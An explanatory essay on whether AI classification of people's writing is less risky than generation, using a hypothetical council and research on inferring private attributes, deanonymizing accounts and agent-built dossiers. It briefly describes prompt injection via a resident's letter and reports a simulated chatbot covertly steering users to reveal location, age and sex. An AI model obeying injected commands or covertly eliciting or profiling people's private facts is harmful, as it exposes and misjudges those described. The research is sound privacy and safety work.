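# Is Classifying People's Content Really Less Risky Than Generating Content?

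## Classification, generation and the risk tiers that separate them

Classification gives a label from a fixed set, or a score, to an input such as a letter or a social media post. Spam filters do this, as does software that flags abusive posts or rates the mood of customer reviews. Generation produces new text, images, sound or code in response to a request, as chatbots and image generators do. Many organisations now use AI for both, often on writing by people who never chose to deal with an AI system.

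Companies and governments that set rules for these uses commonly sort them into risk tiers, such as low or high, that decide which checks apply. Classification tends to land in a lower tier than generation. The European Union's AI Act, for example, exempts some routine sorting of documents from its high-risk rules. The ranking is appealing because a label is short and a chatbot can produce nearly anything, but whether it is right also depends on what happens to the people whose writing the software sorts.

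Organisations that handle people's writing often use three kinds of classification. Sentiment analysis scores a text as positive, negative or neutral, or by emotion. Topic tagging labels a text, or its author, by subject. Prioritization ranks cases or people so that staff deal with some before others. The deployer is the organisation that uses such a system on people, as distinct from the company that built it.

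### How a classifier arrives at a label

A trained classifier learns from examples. People read a few thousand letters and attach the right label to each, and a training program adjusts the classifier's internal numbers until its answers mostly match theirs. Given a new letter, the classifier turns the words into numbers and computes one raw score for each label. A standard formula, the softmax, converts the raw scores into shares that add up to one:

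$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_k$ is the raw score for label $k$ and $p_k$ is its share. Suppose a resident writes that the streetlight outside her flat went out three weeks ago and that she is afraid to walk home. The classifier might give raw scores of 3.0 to "street lighting", 2.0 to "policing", 1.2 to "housing" and −1.0 to "waste collection". The shares are then about 64%, 24%, 11% and 1%.

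A threshold then turns the shares into a decision. If the deployer sets it at 60%, the software files the letter under street lighting. At 70%, the same letter goes to a clerk because no label scores high enough. The classifier's output is the same in both cases, and only the deployer's threshold differs. Google's *Safety settings*, the controls on its Gemini models, work this way. The software rates how probable it is that a text is, say, hate speech, and the developer chooses the level of probability at which to block it. The "Block few" setting blocks only high-probability content. Google gives the example of a video game, where a developer might loosen the filters because dialogue about danger is part of the product.

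Every threshold trades missed cases against false alarms. Recall is the share of cases with some property that the software flags, and the false positive rate is the share of cases without the property that it flags. A lower threshold usually raises both, and precision, the share of flagged cases that have the property, often falls. In the streetlight case, the property might be "this person feels unsafe". Whoever sets the threshold decides how many frightened residents the software may miss to spare the clerks false alarms.

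### The same job, done by a language model

A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary and picks one. The process is the same whether the model is writing an essay or producing a label. Packt's *Understanding general GPT-3 use cases*, a guide for programmers, presents article writing, chatbots and text tagging as uses of one general model that takes in text and returns text.

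Asking such a model for a label used to be a problem because the wording of its answer could vary. *Classification*, a page by dottxt, a company that makes software for controlling model output, gives the example of a customer message that is labeled "Billing" one time and "billing issue" the next. A human reader would not care, but a program that routes messages by exact label would break.

The remedy is to restrict what the model can pick. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) describes a method in which the developer supplies a format, which can include a list of permitted values. Before each token, the software works out which tokens would keep the answer inside that format and sets the probability of all others to zero. Training alone got the model to 93% on OpenAI's test of complicated formats, and adding the restriction raised this to 100%. With the current version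 of the feature, described in OpenAI's *Structured Outputs*, a developer need not worry that the model will invent a value that isn't on the list. In the simplest case, a code sample in vLLM's *OpenAI Chat Completion Structured Outputs*, a general model receives one sentence and can answer only "positive" or "negative".

This arrangement has a side effect that matters later. If $A$ is the set of permitted tokens, the restricted model picks token $t$ from $A$ with probability

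$$P'(t) = \frac{P(t)}{\sum_{s \in A} P(s)}$$

A model restricted to the labels "complaint" and "request" must choose one of them even for a letter thanking a librarian who is about to retire. Without the restriction, the model might put 90% of its probability on words like "thanks", 6% on "complaint" and 4% on "request". The restriction removes the 90% and rescales the rest, so "complaint" rises to 0.06 / 0.10, or 60%. The output looks like an ordinary label, and nobody downstream can tell that the model originally gave it only 6%. A "none of these" option helps, but the deployer has to add it. OpenAI itself warned that restricting output this way does not stop a model from making mistakes within a valid format.

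Labels have also become very easy to create. A trained classifier needs a batch of hand-labelled examples for each new category, which takes weeks and makes people ask whether the category is worth having. With a language model, a clerk can add a category by typing one more word into the list.

### A council with 10,000 letters

A hypothetical city council receives 10,000 letters and emails a month about bins, benefits, damp flats and noisy neighbours. It buys access to one language model and uses it for four tasks. The model drafts a reply to each letter for a clerk to check, tags the letter by topic so that it reaches the right department, scores its mood from very negative to very positive, and ranks the queue so that urgent letters come first.

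| Task | Output | Who reads the output | What the resident sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting a reply | New paragraphs | A clerk, then the resident | The whole reply |
| Tagging by topic | One label from a list | Clerks and managers | Nothing |
| Scoring mood | A number | Clerks and managers | Nothing |
| Ranking the queue | A place in line | Clerks, as the order of their work | A wait, with no reason given |

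Only the first row is generation in the ordinary sense. Most vendors' rules treat it with more suspicion than the other three.

### Where companies write the ranking down

The preference for narrow outputs goes back to the first commercial release of a large language model. When OpenAI opened GPT-3 to outside developers in 2020, its staff reviewed each proposed application before it could go live. They asked how open-ended and risky the application was, who would use it and how the developer planned to handle misuse. The company considered open-endedness a key factor, and thought software that let anyone produce large amounts of custom text from any prompt was especially open to misuse such as spam, harassment and astroturfing (faking a grassroots campaign). Its pre-launch form asked about end users and limits on the length of inputs and outputs, and mentioned the handling of personal data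 as one example in a long list of possible precautions.

By 2021, OpenAI's guidelines had a category called "Almost-always approvable". In *Exploring GPT-3*, Tingiris (2021) walked through the review with a small program that answered questions only from a file of prepared answers. He judged that the program fell into this category because its scope was narrow and it gave no open-ended responses, but he warned that OpenAI still decided case by case. The program was not strictly a classifier, but the reasoning fits a classifier even better because a classifier has a narrower range of answers.

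Tools in the lower tier could still need review. In a thread that a developer called Cents started on OpenAI's forum, another developer described a tool that read public comments, worked out which musicians they were about and tagged them. Users would never see the model's own words. OpenAI replied that the tool still counted as live and should go through review, which usually took a day or two.

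OpenAI has since dropped this system. According to the change log in its *Usage policies* (2023), from October 2022 developers no longer had to wait for approval, and from November 2022 they no longer had to register applications. Generated social media posts had been an earlier concern, and a February 2021 entry clarifies that generators of tweets and Instagram posts were not allowed. The 2023 list of banned uses was organized partly by field and included high-risk government decision-making alongside malware and hateful content. That ban could cover some of what a council does with a ranked queue, depending on how one reads "high-risk".

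Advice to developers continued to treat narrower tasks as less risky. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* states that narrowing the range of inputs or outputs reduces the misuse possible within an application, and that an answer drawn from a checked set of materials can be safer than newly written text. Its example is software that routes a customer's question to the best existing help article, which is in effect a classification task. Google's *Safety guidance* for its Gemini models similarly suggests that developers can lower risk by choosing a narrower task, such as extracting keywords from a passage, or one with more human oversight, such as generating short text that a person will review.

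The same ranking appears in a list of high-risk uses from Databricks, a data company that resells access to OpenAI's models. *OpenAI high risk use case mitigation requirements* has four entries. Chat applications must stick to a topic. Applications open to people outside the customer's organisation must authenticate or log those users. A person must review code written by a model before production use, and image inputs must be low-risk and on topic. No entry covers labelling, scoring or ranking people. This omission doesn't mean Databricks has declared such uses safe, and its customers must still follow other rules, including the AI companies' own bans on certain ways of classifying individuals. But under this list, a council would have to meet extra requirements to put a chatbot on its website and none to score the mood of every resident who wrote in.

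Microsoft's *Azure Open AI examples*, a list of permitted uses for OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud, makes a similar but milder distinction. Classification and sentiment analysis are open to a customer's own staff and to outside users who log in. Summarising is further restricted to topics built into the application, and at least one conversational use is for internal staff only. However, code generation has the same user limits as classification, so the list does not consistently place tighter limits on generation.

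The California Department of Technology's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Risk Assessment* (2025) requires state agencies to rate each generative AI tool by the data it handles and the decisions it feeds, and to take the highest rating that applies. Personal information puts a tool in the High tier. Examples in the Moderate tier include chatbots and code tools, while the Low tier includes both spam filters and software that creates images, video and advertisements. The department's definition of personal information covers home addresses and statements attributed to an individual, so a tool that read residents' letters would rate High whether it drafted replies or only tagged them. The scheme applies only to generative AI, so an agency could buy an older, purpose-built classifier without completing the assessment.

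### The case for the lower tier

The vendors' ranking rests on sound engineering. A model that can return only "housing", "roads", "waste" or "other" cannot return a slur, a made-up court case or instructions for a weapon, however hard somebody tries to make it. This guarantee matters a great deal in preventing the gravest misuse of language models, because for generation developers must rely on training and filters that work most of the time.

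It also limits what an attacker can do. A resident could hide a command in a letter, telling the model to ignore its instructions, which security researchers call prompt injection. If the model is drafting replies, the result could be almost any text on council letterhead. If it is tagging, the worst result is a wrong tag. (In a ranking task the wrong answer might be "urgent", which the resident would presumably enjoy, at the expense of everyone behind them in the queue.)

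Closed outputs are easier to test, too. The council can have clerks label 500 letters by hand, run the model on the same letters and count the disagreements. It has no equally simple way to check whether 500 drafted replies are accurate, polite and legally safe.

A tag also stays inside the organisation, so it doesn't add to the false or abusive material in public. A person usually reads it before anyone acts on it, a practice OpenAI recommends wherever possible and especially when the stakes are high.

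Closed output is guaranteed to contain no slurs or recipes, but deployers have good reason to open it a little. dottxt recommends adding a field where the model gives its evidence for the label, so that reviewers can check the decision. The model writes new text in that field and can invent a fact about the letter's author. Even without the field, a label is a claim that may be false, so tagging a letter "abusive" can put a false accusation in the records.

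Human review is a weaker safeguard for sorting than for drafting. A clerk checking a drafted reply can compare it with the letter beside it on the screen, but a clerk checking tags has to reread the letters, which is the work the council bought the software to avoid. At two minutes a letter, 10,000 letters take about 333 hours a month, or roughly two full-time jobs. Ranking is worse because it determines which letters the clerk reads at all on a busy day. OpenAI advises that reviewers should have easy access to the original material, but a clerk working through a ranked queue may never reach the letter at position 9,000, even though it is available.

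Narrower output has also proved less safe than expected at least once. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) says the company capped the length of generated text because it expected long, misleading political articles. A pilot study of long-form writing found that the caps did little to reduce policy violations, and the company came to think that short posts boosting misleading content might be the bigger danger. This doesn't count against the guarantee above, because a length cap is a much looser restriction than a closed list, but it shows that the form of an output can be a poor guide to the harm it does.

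### Whose risk the tiers measure

The reasons for placing classification in a lower risk tier nearly all concern the person who reads the output rather than the person being labelled. Generated text can hurt readers with slurs, mislead them with invented facts or give them dangerous recipes. On this view, a label is harmless because it contains so little to read.

The assumption is sometimes explicit. Google's *Safety guidance* defines safety as a model's ability to avoid harming "its users", and its examples of harm are toxic language and content that promotes stereotypes. The user of the council's tagging tool is the clerk, so this definition doesn't cover harm to the resident whose letter is the input.

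OpenAI's early documentation had a similar slant. A reply in the forum thread *Understanding the Guidelines for Chatbots* quotes its list of risks: false information, discriminatory attitudes, distress, incitement to violence and physical damage. Discrimination is on the list because the system might persuade users to believe harmful things about a group. The quoted list doesn't mention that a system might itself treat members of the group worse, by scoring them lower or putting them further back in a queue. OpenAI's enforcement had the same focus, with detectors for outputs that broke its content rules in categories such as hate speech, violence and self-harm. These detectors would presumably not flag a spreadsheet of 10,000 mood scores.

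The companies' general principles are broad enough to cover third parties such as the resident. OpenAI's 2021 guidelines, as quoted by Tingiris, defined safety as freedom from conditions that can cause physical, psychological or social harm "to people", not only to users. Google tells developers to research their end users "and others who might be affected" by the results. Microsoft's *Transparency note for Sentiment Analysis* counts the people a system affects as part of the system, separately from those who use it. OpenAI's *Best practices for deploying language models* lists classifying people by protected characteristics as a use to prohibit. The focus narrows when somebody turns these principles into a list of risky applications and asks mainly how much text the system can produce and who will see it.

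### Five questions for comparing harms

Google asks developers to weigh how likely and how serious a harm is. That works fairly well when the person harmed is the user, who will notice and complain, but it leaves out too much when the person may never learn that a system was involved. A fair comparison of classification with generation requires answering at least five questions about each harm.

- How severe is it for the person it reaches? A drafted reply with the wrong bin day costs a resident a week's wait. A report of a gas smell that the model files under "parks" could cost a life. Generation has the graver worst case overall, if one counts help with weapons.
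- How many people does it reach? A chatbot affects those who use it, while the council's tagger processes everyone who writes in.
- How likely is it? The most severe harms of generation may be rare, and small sorting errors are certain to occur at volume. If the tagger gets 3% of letters wrong, it misfiles 300 a month.
- How visible is it to the person harmed? A resident can read a bad reply and object to it. A resident whose letter sits in the wrong department sees only silence, which is also what a slow council looks like.
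- How reversible is it? The council can correct a mistaken reply with a second letter. A mood score that staff have copied into a resident's file may colour the next decision about that person, and the one after it, long after anyone remembers where the score came from.

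## Inferring private facts from ordinary writing

Software can also use what people wrote or did to work out facts they never stated, which is called attribute inference. A complaint about a bus route can reveal the writer's town, and a question about cooking without salt can hint at high blood pressure. Some of these facts are sensitive attributes, which law or custom protects, such as health, religion, ethnicity, sexual orientation and political opinion. The task is often still classification, since the model reads a text and picks a label such as "married" or "low income" from a short list, and a filter for abusive language would not block any of these inferences.

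Privacy research on language models has mostly dealt with memorization, in which a model repeats personal details from its training data. Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Beyond Memorization* that memorization can expose only what was in the training data, while inference works on any text somebody pastes into a prompt. They knew of no earlier study of what off-the-shelf language models could infer this way, though several have followed.

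### How a model guesses

An attacker (or an employer or marketing department) collects what a person has written, such as every comment under one username, and pastes it into a prompt template that tells the model which attributes to guess. The model returns a value for each attribute, often as three ranked guesses with reasons. Researchers test how well this works by checking the guesses against the truth.

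The wording of the prompt varies a lot. *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant* (2026) tells the model that it is "an expert investigator with years of experience in online profiling". *GraphProfiler* (2026) uses a more cautious prompt that asks for one attribute at a time, with a confidence rating from 1 to 5 and a short explanation of the clues. It also forbids guessing from stereotypes and permits the answer "Unknown".

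*Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) gives the attacker's goal as a formula. Slightly simplified, for $N$ people and $k$ attributes, the attacker looks for the model and the prompt that maximize

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\mathbb{I}\left(\hat{y}_i^{(j)} = y_i^{(j)}\right)$$

Here $y_i^{(j)}$ is the true value of attribute $j$ for person $i$, and $\hat{y}_i^{(j)}$ is the model's guess. The symbol $\mathbb{I}$ equals 1 if the two match and 0 if they don't. The sum gives the average number of correct guesses per person, and dividing it by $k$ gives the share of guesses that are correct. All mistakes are weighted equally, so a wrong age counts as much as a wrong religion, although the two could affect the person very differently.

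Suppose a man posts this on a parenting forum under an invented username:

> I did twelve hours on the ward, took the tram home in my scrubs and walked up the ginnel in the rain. I got in just in time to test our youngest for her SATs before iftar.

He hasn't given his job, city, age, religion or sex. A model might still answer as follows.

| Attribute | Clue | First guess | Truth | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
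| Occupation | A ward, scrubs and a twelve-hour shift | Nurse | Nurse | 1 |
| Location | "Ginnel" is a northern English word for an alley, and the city has trams | Manchester | Manchester | 1 |
| Age | SATs are tests that children in England take at 10 or 11 | 35 to 44 | 41 | 1 |
| Religion | Iftar is the meal that ends each day's fast in Ramadan | Muslim | Muslim | 1 |
| Sex | Most nurses are women | Female | Male | 0 |

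The model gets four out of five right, or 80%. Its guess about location combines weak clues. Many towns in the north of England have ginnels and several British cities have trams, but few places have both, and Manchester is the biggest of them. If the man lived in Sheffield, the first guess would be wrong, but three guesses would probably include the right city. This is why researchers report both top-1 accuracy (the first guess is right) and top-3 accuracy (one of the first three is right). The model gets his sex wrong because it relies on a stereotype about nurses instead of anything he wrote, which the *GraphProfiler* prompt would rule out.

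Staab and colleagues note that the attacker doesn't have to train a model to do this, and so doesn't need a list of people whose religion or income is already known.

### From Facebook likes to Reddit comments

Researchers were inferring private facts from personal data before chatbots. In *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (2013), Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel predicted people's private traits from traces such as Facebook likes. Likes are convenient data because a person has either liked a given page or not, while free text is much messier. Researchers had long tried to profile authors from their writing, but they mostly focused on one or two attributes, usually age and gender.

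Staab and colleagues tried to infer eight attributes at once: age, sex, education, occupation, relationship status, income, place of residence and place of birth. They randomly sampled 520 public Reddit profiles, with 5,814 comments from 2012 to early 2016, from forums where people were likely to reveal something personal. They spent about 112 hours reading the profiles and labelling the attributes themselves because they did not want to hand personal data to contractors. For each label they recorded how sure they were and how hard it had been to work out, and they kept the 1,066 labels about which they were at least "quite certain".

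They then gave the comments to nine models. GPT-4, the best of them, got 85.5% of the attributes right on its first guess and 95.2% within three guesses. The models had only the comments, while the human labellers could also see which forum each comment came from and use a search engine. Even so, GPT-4 recovered many of the 51 labels that the humans could only work out from the name of a forum. The researchers estimated that the model needed about a hundredth of the money and 1/240 of the time that the labellers did, which would cut 112 hours of reading to about half an hour.

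The researchers never asked the Reddit users whether the labels were correct, so the 85.5% measures how often GPT-4 agreed with careful human readers, and both could be wrong about the same person. Labels also exist only where a human found a clue, so the test doesn't show how often a model invents an answer for people who left none. An organisation that runs one prompt over everybody's mail would constantly encounter such people, and a model without an "Unknown" option would have to guess about all of them.

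The same researchers also simulated a chatbot that acts friendly but has a hidden instruction to find out the user's location, age and sex. After each message, the model wrote a private summary of what it had inferred so far, then asked a question designed to draw out what was missing. The users were also simulated, with instructions not to reveal these facts. Across 224 conversations, the chatbot got 59% of the facts right. Because this system generates questions and classifies the answers, a rule that rates generation and classification separately would miss the risk of combining them.

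GPT-4 and the other models in this test are now several generations old. Later work has moved from guessing facts about the person behind a username to identifying that person.

### Putting a name to an account

A few ordinary facts are usually enough to identify someone. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Paleka and colleagues, 2026) cites an older finding that zip code, birth date and gender together uniquely identify 87% of Americans. Pseudonymous accounts still stayed anonymous for a long time because matching them to real people required either well-organized databases or a skilled, patient person.

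Lermen and colleagues automated the search for the same person across two collections of pseudonymous writing. A language model extracts identifying details such as a job, a town or a hobby. A search step then finds the most similar profiles in the other collection, and the model reasons over the top candidates to decide whether any is the same person. They tested the software by linking accounts on Hacker News, a technology forum, to LinkedIn profiles, by matching users across Reddit's film communities, and by splitting a user's Reddit history into an earlier and a later half and checking whether it could rejoin them.

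At best the software reached 68% recall at 90% precision, meaning that for every 100 accounts that had a match, it found the right match for 68 and made seven or eight wrong matches. The best method without a language model got close to 0% recall at the same precision. The LinkedIn test relied on people whose own profiles mentioned the other account. They are probably less careful than someone with a reason to hide, so recall could be lower for a cautious whistleblower. But most pseudonymous posters are not whistleblowers and have taken few precautions beyond using a pseudonym.

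### Dossiers at a hundred dollars each

For most people, the best protection has been that nobody would spend the hours it takes to connect a forum post to a family photo and then to a property record. American law calls this practical obscurity. The EU's highest court recognised a similar idea in 2014, when it made Google drop an old newspaper notice of a man's debt from its search results. The court reasoned that a search engine that pulls scattered facts together can intrude on someone's privacy even if each source is public.

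Paleka, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling*, measured how much of this protection is left. They built an AI agent, a model that can carry out a long series of actions such as searches on its own, and had it write dossiers on consenting volunteers. The agent started with each volunteer's name and enough detail to rule out other people with the same name. It used only sources that anyone can query online. These included social networks, public registers, photographs and commercial databases, some of which search data from past leaks, according to an article on a Russian security news site (Antipov, 2026, *Интернет помнит всё, а ИИ знает, где искать. Эпоха цифровой анонимности заканчивается*).

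About 140 people volunteered, and 89 of them read their whole dossier and filled in a questionnaire. The average dossier had about 12,800 words and 12 photographs and cost around $100. Participants rated its accuracy at an average of 8.2 out of 10, and the median participant estimated that a person would need 30 hours to produce the same thing. About 80% found at least one fact they had considered extremely hard to discover, and 27% thought that disclosure could do serious harm.

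Some of the findings came from clues that few people would think to protect. The agent worked out one man's street and house number from his family's email domain, which abbreviated them. "I don't think this is recorded anywhere on the internet," he said. The agent found another volunteer's affair by comparing the dates of two relationships, which overlapped. It also guessed the addresses of unlisted parts of websites, and inferred time zones from the timestamps that programmers' tools attach to their work. One participant had not expected a link to their father because neither of them had ever mentioned it publicly, which suggests that people can be bad at foreseeing such inferences.

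To compare the agent with professionals, the researchers hired three private investigators at an average of $72 an hour. The investigators and the agent answered 88 questions about the families, relationships and whereabouts of seven volunteers. The investigators could use paid databases and AI tools. Each investigation took about four hours, cost $284 on average and got 55% of the answers right. The agent reached the same score for $16. With an average budget of $70 it reached 78%, and it answered 15 questions that none of the investigators could.

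Seven people is a small sample, and the rules barred the investigators from interviewing anyone, visiting places or using some of their usual online sources. An investigator without these limits would presumably do better but cost more. The 30 hours is also only an estimate by the volunteers, most of whom don't know how investigators work, and 12% of them doubted that a specialist could have compiled such a dossier at all. The accuracy figures seem more reliable, since the volunteers are well placed to check claims about where they live or whom they dated.

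Even if the true cost advantage were much smaller, it would change the economics of profiling. At the investigators' rate, 30 hours of work costs about $2,160. Profiling 10,000 people, the number who write to the council in a month, would cost over $21 million by hand and about $1 million with the agent. That is still too much to spend out of idle curiosity, but a government that wants to know who its critics are could easily afford it, as could a campaign that wants to give each profile to a model that writes persuasive messages.

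An agent that anyone can use to investigate anyone removes two limits on existing ways of uncovering private facts. Data brokers and facial-search services could already do much of this, but they rely on specialised datasets. Detectives could too, but they have to choose their targets.

The study is poor evidence that a tool with six permitted labels is dangerous, so it should be used cautiously as an argument against ranking classification below generation. A dossier is thousands of words of generated text, and most vendors' rules would already treat an agent free to search the web with suspicion. The Reddit experiment is better evidence, because several of its attributes had short lists of possible answers and a single prompt was enough. In both cases, however, the person at risk is the one described rather than the reader.

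### What an assistant's messages give away

Private facts can also be inferred from text that a model has written on someone's behalf. Many people now let an AI assistant that remembers their past conversations answer routine messages. In *InferPriv*, Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested whether the recipients of these messages can work out things the user never agreed to share.

Huang and colleagues invented ten people, each with 27 ordinary memories about work, hobbies and shopping, and added three records that pointed to one sensitive fact. The facts included type 1 diabetes, pregnancy, insomnia, being Jewish or Muslim, and low income. The assistant had to answer an everyday request, such as booking a hotel or ordering a company dinner. A second model, playing the recipient, saw only the reply and guessed up to three private attributes of the sender. Leaks were counted only for the 98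 combinations of fact and task where the assistant could do the task without using the fact.

A guesser will sometimes be right by luck. To remove this effect, the researchers had the assistant answer the same request without the sensitive records and subtracted the rate of correct guesses:

$$\text{leakage} = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{i \le 5} I(y_i) - \max_{i \le 5} I(y_i^{\varnothing})\right]$$

The assistant writes five replies $y_i$ with the sensitive records in memory and five replies $y_i^{\varnothing}$ without them. The indicator $I$ is 1 if the guesser names the fact and 0 otherwise. Because of the maximum, one revealing reply out of five counts as a leak. The average covers all people, facts and tasks. The table compares this measure with the share of cases in which a reply named the fact outright. The inference figures count only the guesser's first guess.

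| Model | Named outright | Inferred | Named outright, with privacy instruction | Inferred, with privacy instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 10.3% | 35.8% | 0.0% | 21.0% |
| Sonnet-5.5 | 5.1% | 23.5% | 0.9% | 14.6% |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 3.7% | 16.6% | 0.0% | 13.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 34.0% | 53.7% | 2.9% | 23.9% |
| Muse-Spark-1.3 | 55.2% | 59.7% | 14.7% | 33.4% |

The privacy instruction was not to overshare and to include only what the recipient needed. It nearly eliminated outright disclosure in most models, but a good deal of leakage remained in requests such as a mini-fridge for temperature-sensitive medication, a low-sodium meal or a return before sundown on Friday. The tasks did not call for most of these requests. Giving GPT-6.1-Sol more time to reason did not help much, as its leakage under the instruction stayed between 21% and 25% at low, medium and high effort.

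These rates are somewhat pessimistic because the people are synthetic, the guesser is told to look for secrets, and counting the worst of five replies overstates the risk from any single message. A busy hotel clerk may infer nothing from a request for a fridge, but the clerk's employer could run the same guessing prompt on every booking message at almost no cost.

This case is hard to categorize as a risk of either generation or classification. The assistant generates a polite, accurate message that would pass any content filter, and the harm happens when somebody classifies the person who sent it.

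### Being exposed and being misjudged

A guess about a person exposes something they may have kept private if it is correct, and gives someone else a false belief about them if it is wrong. These harms call for different remedies, but an accuracy figure does not distinguish between them.

In the Reddit experiment, GPT-4 was most accurate on sex (98%), place of birth (93%), relationship status (92%) and location (86%). It did worse on age (78%), occupation (72%) and education (68%), and worst on income (63%), which is probably what a lender or a benefits office would most like to know. Some of the income errors were near misses, since GPT-4 tended to answer "low income" when the label was "no income". Counting its second guess raised the income score to 87%. I would not rely on the exact ranking, because the researchers had only 40 income labels to test and the order may differ for current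 models.

The dossiers were much more accurate, but they were also long, and nearly 97% of the participants found at least one error. In a detailed check of 20 volunteers' dossiers, about 3% of the claims were false and about 2% could not be settled. The agent found a Facebook page that one volunteer's family had made for its cat and identified the cat as the volunteer's sister. It also accused a participant of exaggerating their achievements, and the participant said that such a charge could ruin a career. According to a Chinese article on the study, 爱范儿's *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026), 13% of the false statements that were assessed could have caused serious harm. If a dossier contains 300 separate claims, these rates imply about nine false ones, of which about one could cause serious harm. Nothing in the dossier would distinguish that claim from the hundreds of true ones.

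For many sensitive attributes, a person who learns of a false guess must either let it stand or reveal private information to correct it. A woman whom a retailer has wrongly tagged as pregnant can correct the record only by telling the retailer that she is not. A man whom an official has wrongly tagged as belonging to some faith has to state his real one, or say that he has none.

Greater accuracy also has a different effect here than in ordinary tagging, where every resident gains if the council's software gets better at telling road complaints from housing complaints. As the software gets better at guessing who is ill, fewer residents suffer from false beliefs about them but more are exposed, so no error rate removes both harms. The error rate is also hard to measure. Clerks can check topic tags by reading 500 letters, but to check guesses about religion they would have to know the religion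 of 500 residents, and the law is meant to discourage collecting that information.

How much a wrong guess matters depends on who makes it. An advertiser loses little by showing pram ads to the wrong person, while a government that monitors people may act on a single label.

### Removing names and identifiers

Removing personal details before anyone analyses a text, as is usually advised, gave the Reddit commenters only partial protection. Staab and colleagues ran the comments through a commercial anonymizer from Microsoft, which replaced names, places, organisations, dates, ages, numbers and sums of money with asterisks. GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from about 86% to about 55%, which is still high for texts from which the software was supposed to have removed every mention of a place.

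The tool worked best where the writer had stated the fact more or less directly. On the easiest labels, accuracy fell from 85% to 44%. It fell by 19 points on the second level of difficulty and 14 on the third. The drop was larger on the fourth level, at 32 points, because guesses there often depended on looking something up, such as the name of a local event, and deleting the name made the lookup much harder. On the hardest level, accuracy fell only from 69% to 62%, a difference of one or two answers, since that level had no more than 20 labels.

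Such a tool would delete "twelve" from the nurse's post, and possibly the names of the tests and the meal. It would probably leave ordinary words like "ward", "scrubs", "tram" and "ginnel", from which someone could still infer his job and city.

Huang and colleagues found the same weakness in an assistant's memory. Deleting the names of sensitive conditions from the records did little to reduce leakage when other evidence of the conditions remained. For example, a tax document no longer mentioned type 1 diabetes but still listed glucose monitors and insulin. With the privacy instruction in place, the deletions reduced leakage from GPT-6.1-Sol only from 21.0% to 20.6%.

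### Rewriting and decoys

A better approach is to have one language model guess private attributes from the text and list the clues it relied on, then have another rewrite the text to remove those clues or make them vaguer. Huang and colleagues suggest running such a rewriter on an assistant's replies before they are sent, and filtering out of the assistant's memory whatever the task doesn't require. They did not test either idea.

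An anonymized version of the nurse's post might read "Long shift, then home in the rain. Just in time to help our youngest with schoolwork before dinner." The city, job and religion are gone, but so are the SATs, which he would need to mention if he wanted to ask other parents how to revise for them. *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant* proposes removing only the details that don't serve the writer's purpose. Here that would mean keeping the tests and cutting the tram, so readers could still estimate his age. Saying anything useful reveals some private information, and a letter to a public body reveals a lot. A resident who wants the council to fix a damp bedroom has to give an address, and may well have to mention a child's asthma.

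Rewriting also protects only what a person writes from now on, not old posts that someone has already copied or what relatives and friends put online. In the dossier study, some of the most unexpected findings came from relatives and acquaintances.

One volunteer in that study tried planting false information instead. The researchers added an imaginary girlfriend to the acknowledgements of a paper, changed a birth year and home town on social media, and adjusted the dates of an internship on LinkedIn. The agent cross-checked its sources and wrote in the dossier that the target was using light, deliberate obfuscation. The imaginary girlfriend had the most effect, but only made the agent use about 5% more of its budget. This is a single case with mild decoys, so a more determined effort might work better.

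### Refusals by the model

The companies that run the models could also have them decline such requests, but in 2023 the models mostly complied. Staab and colleagues found that Meta's models refused none of their profiling prompts, Anthropic's refused 2.8% and Google's 10.7%. Many of Google's refusals involved comments on topics such as domestic violence, which may have set off a different safety filter. Developers at the time trained models to avoid offensive and dangerous answers, which would not include a guess about somebody's home town.

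Refusals are still inconsistent in 2026. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (2026) tested 17 requests for targeting individuals, including inferring a home address from the location tags on photos and unmasking anonymous accounts. Asked to profile someone, ChatGPT described how to start from usernames and known associates and compare them across public records, social media and data brokers to find possible addresses and daily routines. Asked for a way to classify people's politics in bulk, it explained which features of their language to measure and which type of model to train, but declined to write a script, which a competent programmer could write with little difficulty.

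Of the volunteers who had seen their own dossiers, 42% said AI assistants should usually decline to profile people, and 14% said they should usually help. Paleka and colleagues did not release their agent, and they want AI companies to test new models for invasive profiling before release, as the companies do for hacking.

However, a refusal depends on the request looking like profiling. Prompts that cast the model as an investigator or ask for a stranger's address are easy to spot. An instruction to tag each incoming letter with "household type", "likely first language" and "vulnerability" looks like office work, and a model that refused it would also refuse a lot of legitimate sorting.

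## Scoring mood and distress

A council that tags residents as vulnerable may be trying to help them. A few of the 10,000 letters it receives each month may come from people close to suicide, and a clerk reading in order could reach those letters weeks too late. Software that scores each letter for mood or distress is meant to move them to the front, but it also has to rate the emotions of thousands of people who wrote about routine matters such as bin collection.

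### Word lists, trained classifiers and language models

The oldest method uses a dictionary that marks words as positive or negative, or links them to emotions such as fear and trust. The software looks up every word in a text and adds up the marks. *Modeling the public attitude towards organic foods* used a list that covers eight emotions and two sentiments. Each word gets a 1 for every emotion associated with it and a 0 for the rest. With $P$ positive words, $N$ negative words and $W$ words in total, one common way to get a single score is

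$$s = \frac{P - N}{W}$$

Suppose a widow writes this to the council:

> Thank you for the lovely letter telling my late husband that he owes £212. I was delighted to open it.

A word list might class "thank", "lovely" and "delighted" as positive and "owes" as negative. The letter has 20 words, so its score is (3 − 1) / 20, or +0.10, and the council records the resident as mildly content.

A trained classifier can learn combinations of words, so it need not score "not happy" as happy. But it reproduces the judgments of the people who labelled its training examples, and it works best on texts similar to those examples.

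A good language model would probably recognise that someone who says they are delighted by a bill addressed to their dead husband is being sarcastic. *Enhancing Sentiment Classification and Irony Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which GPT-4 matched or beat specialised sentiment classifiers without being given examples.

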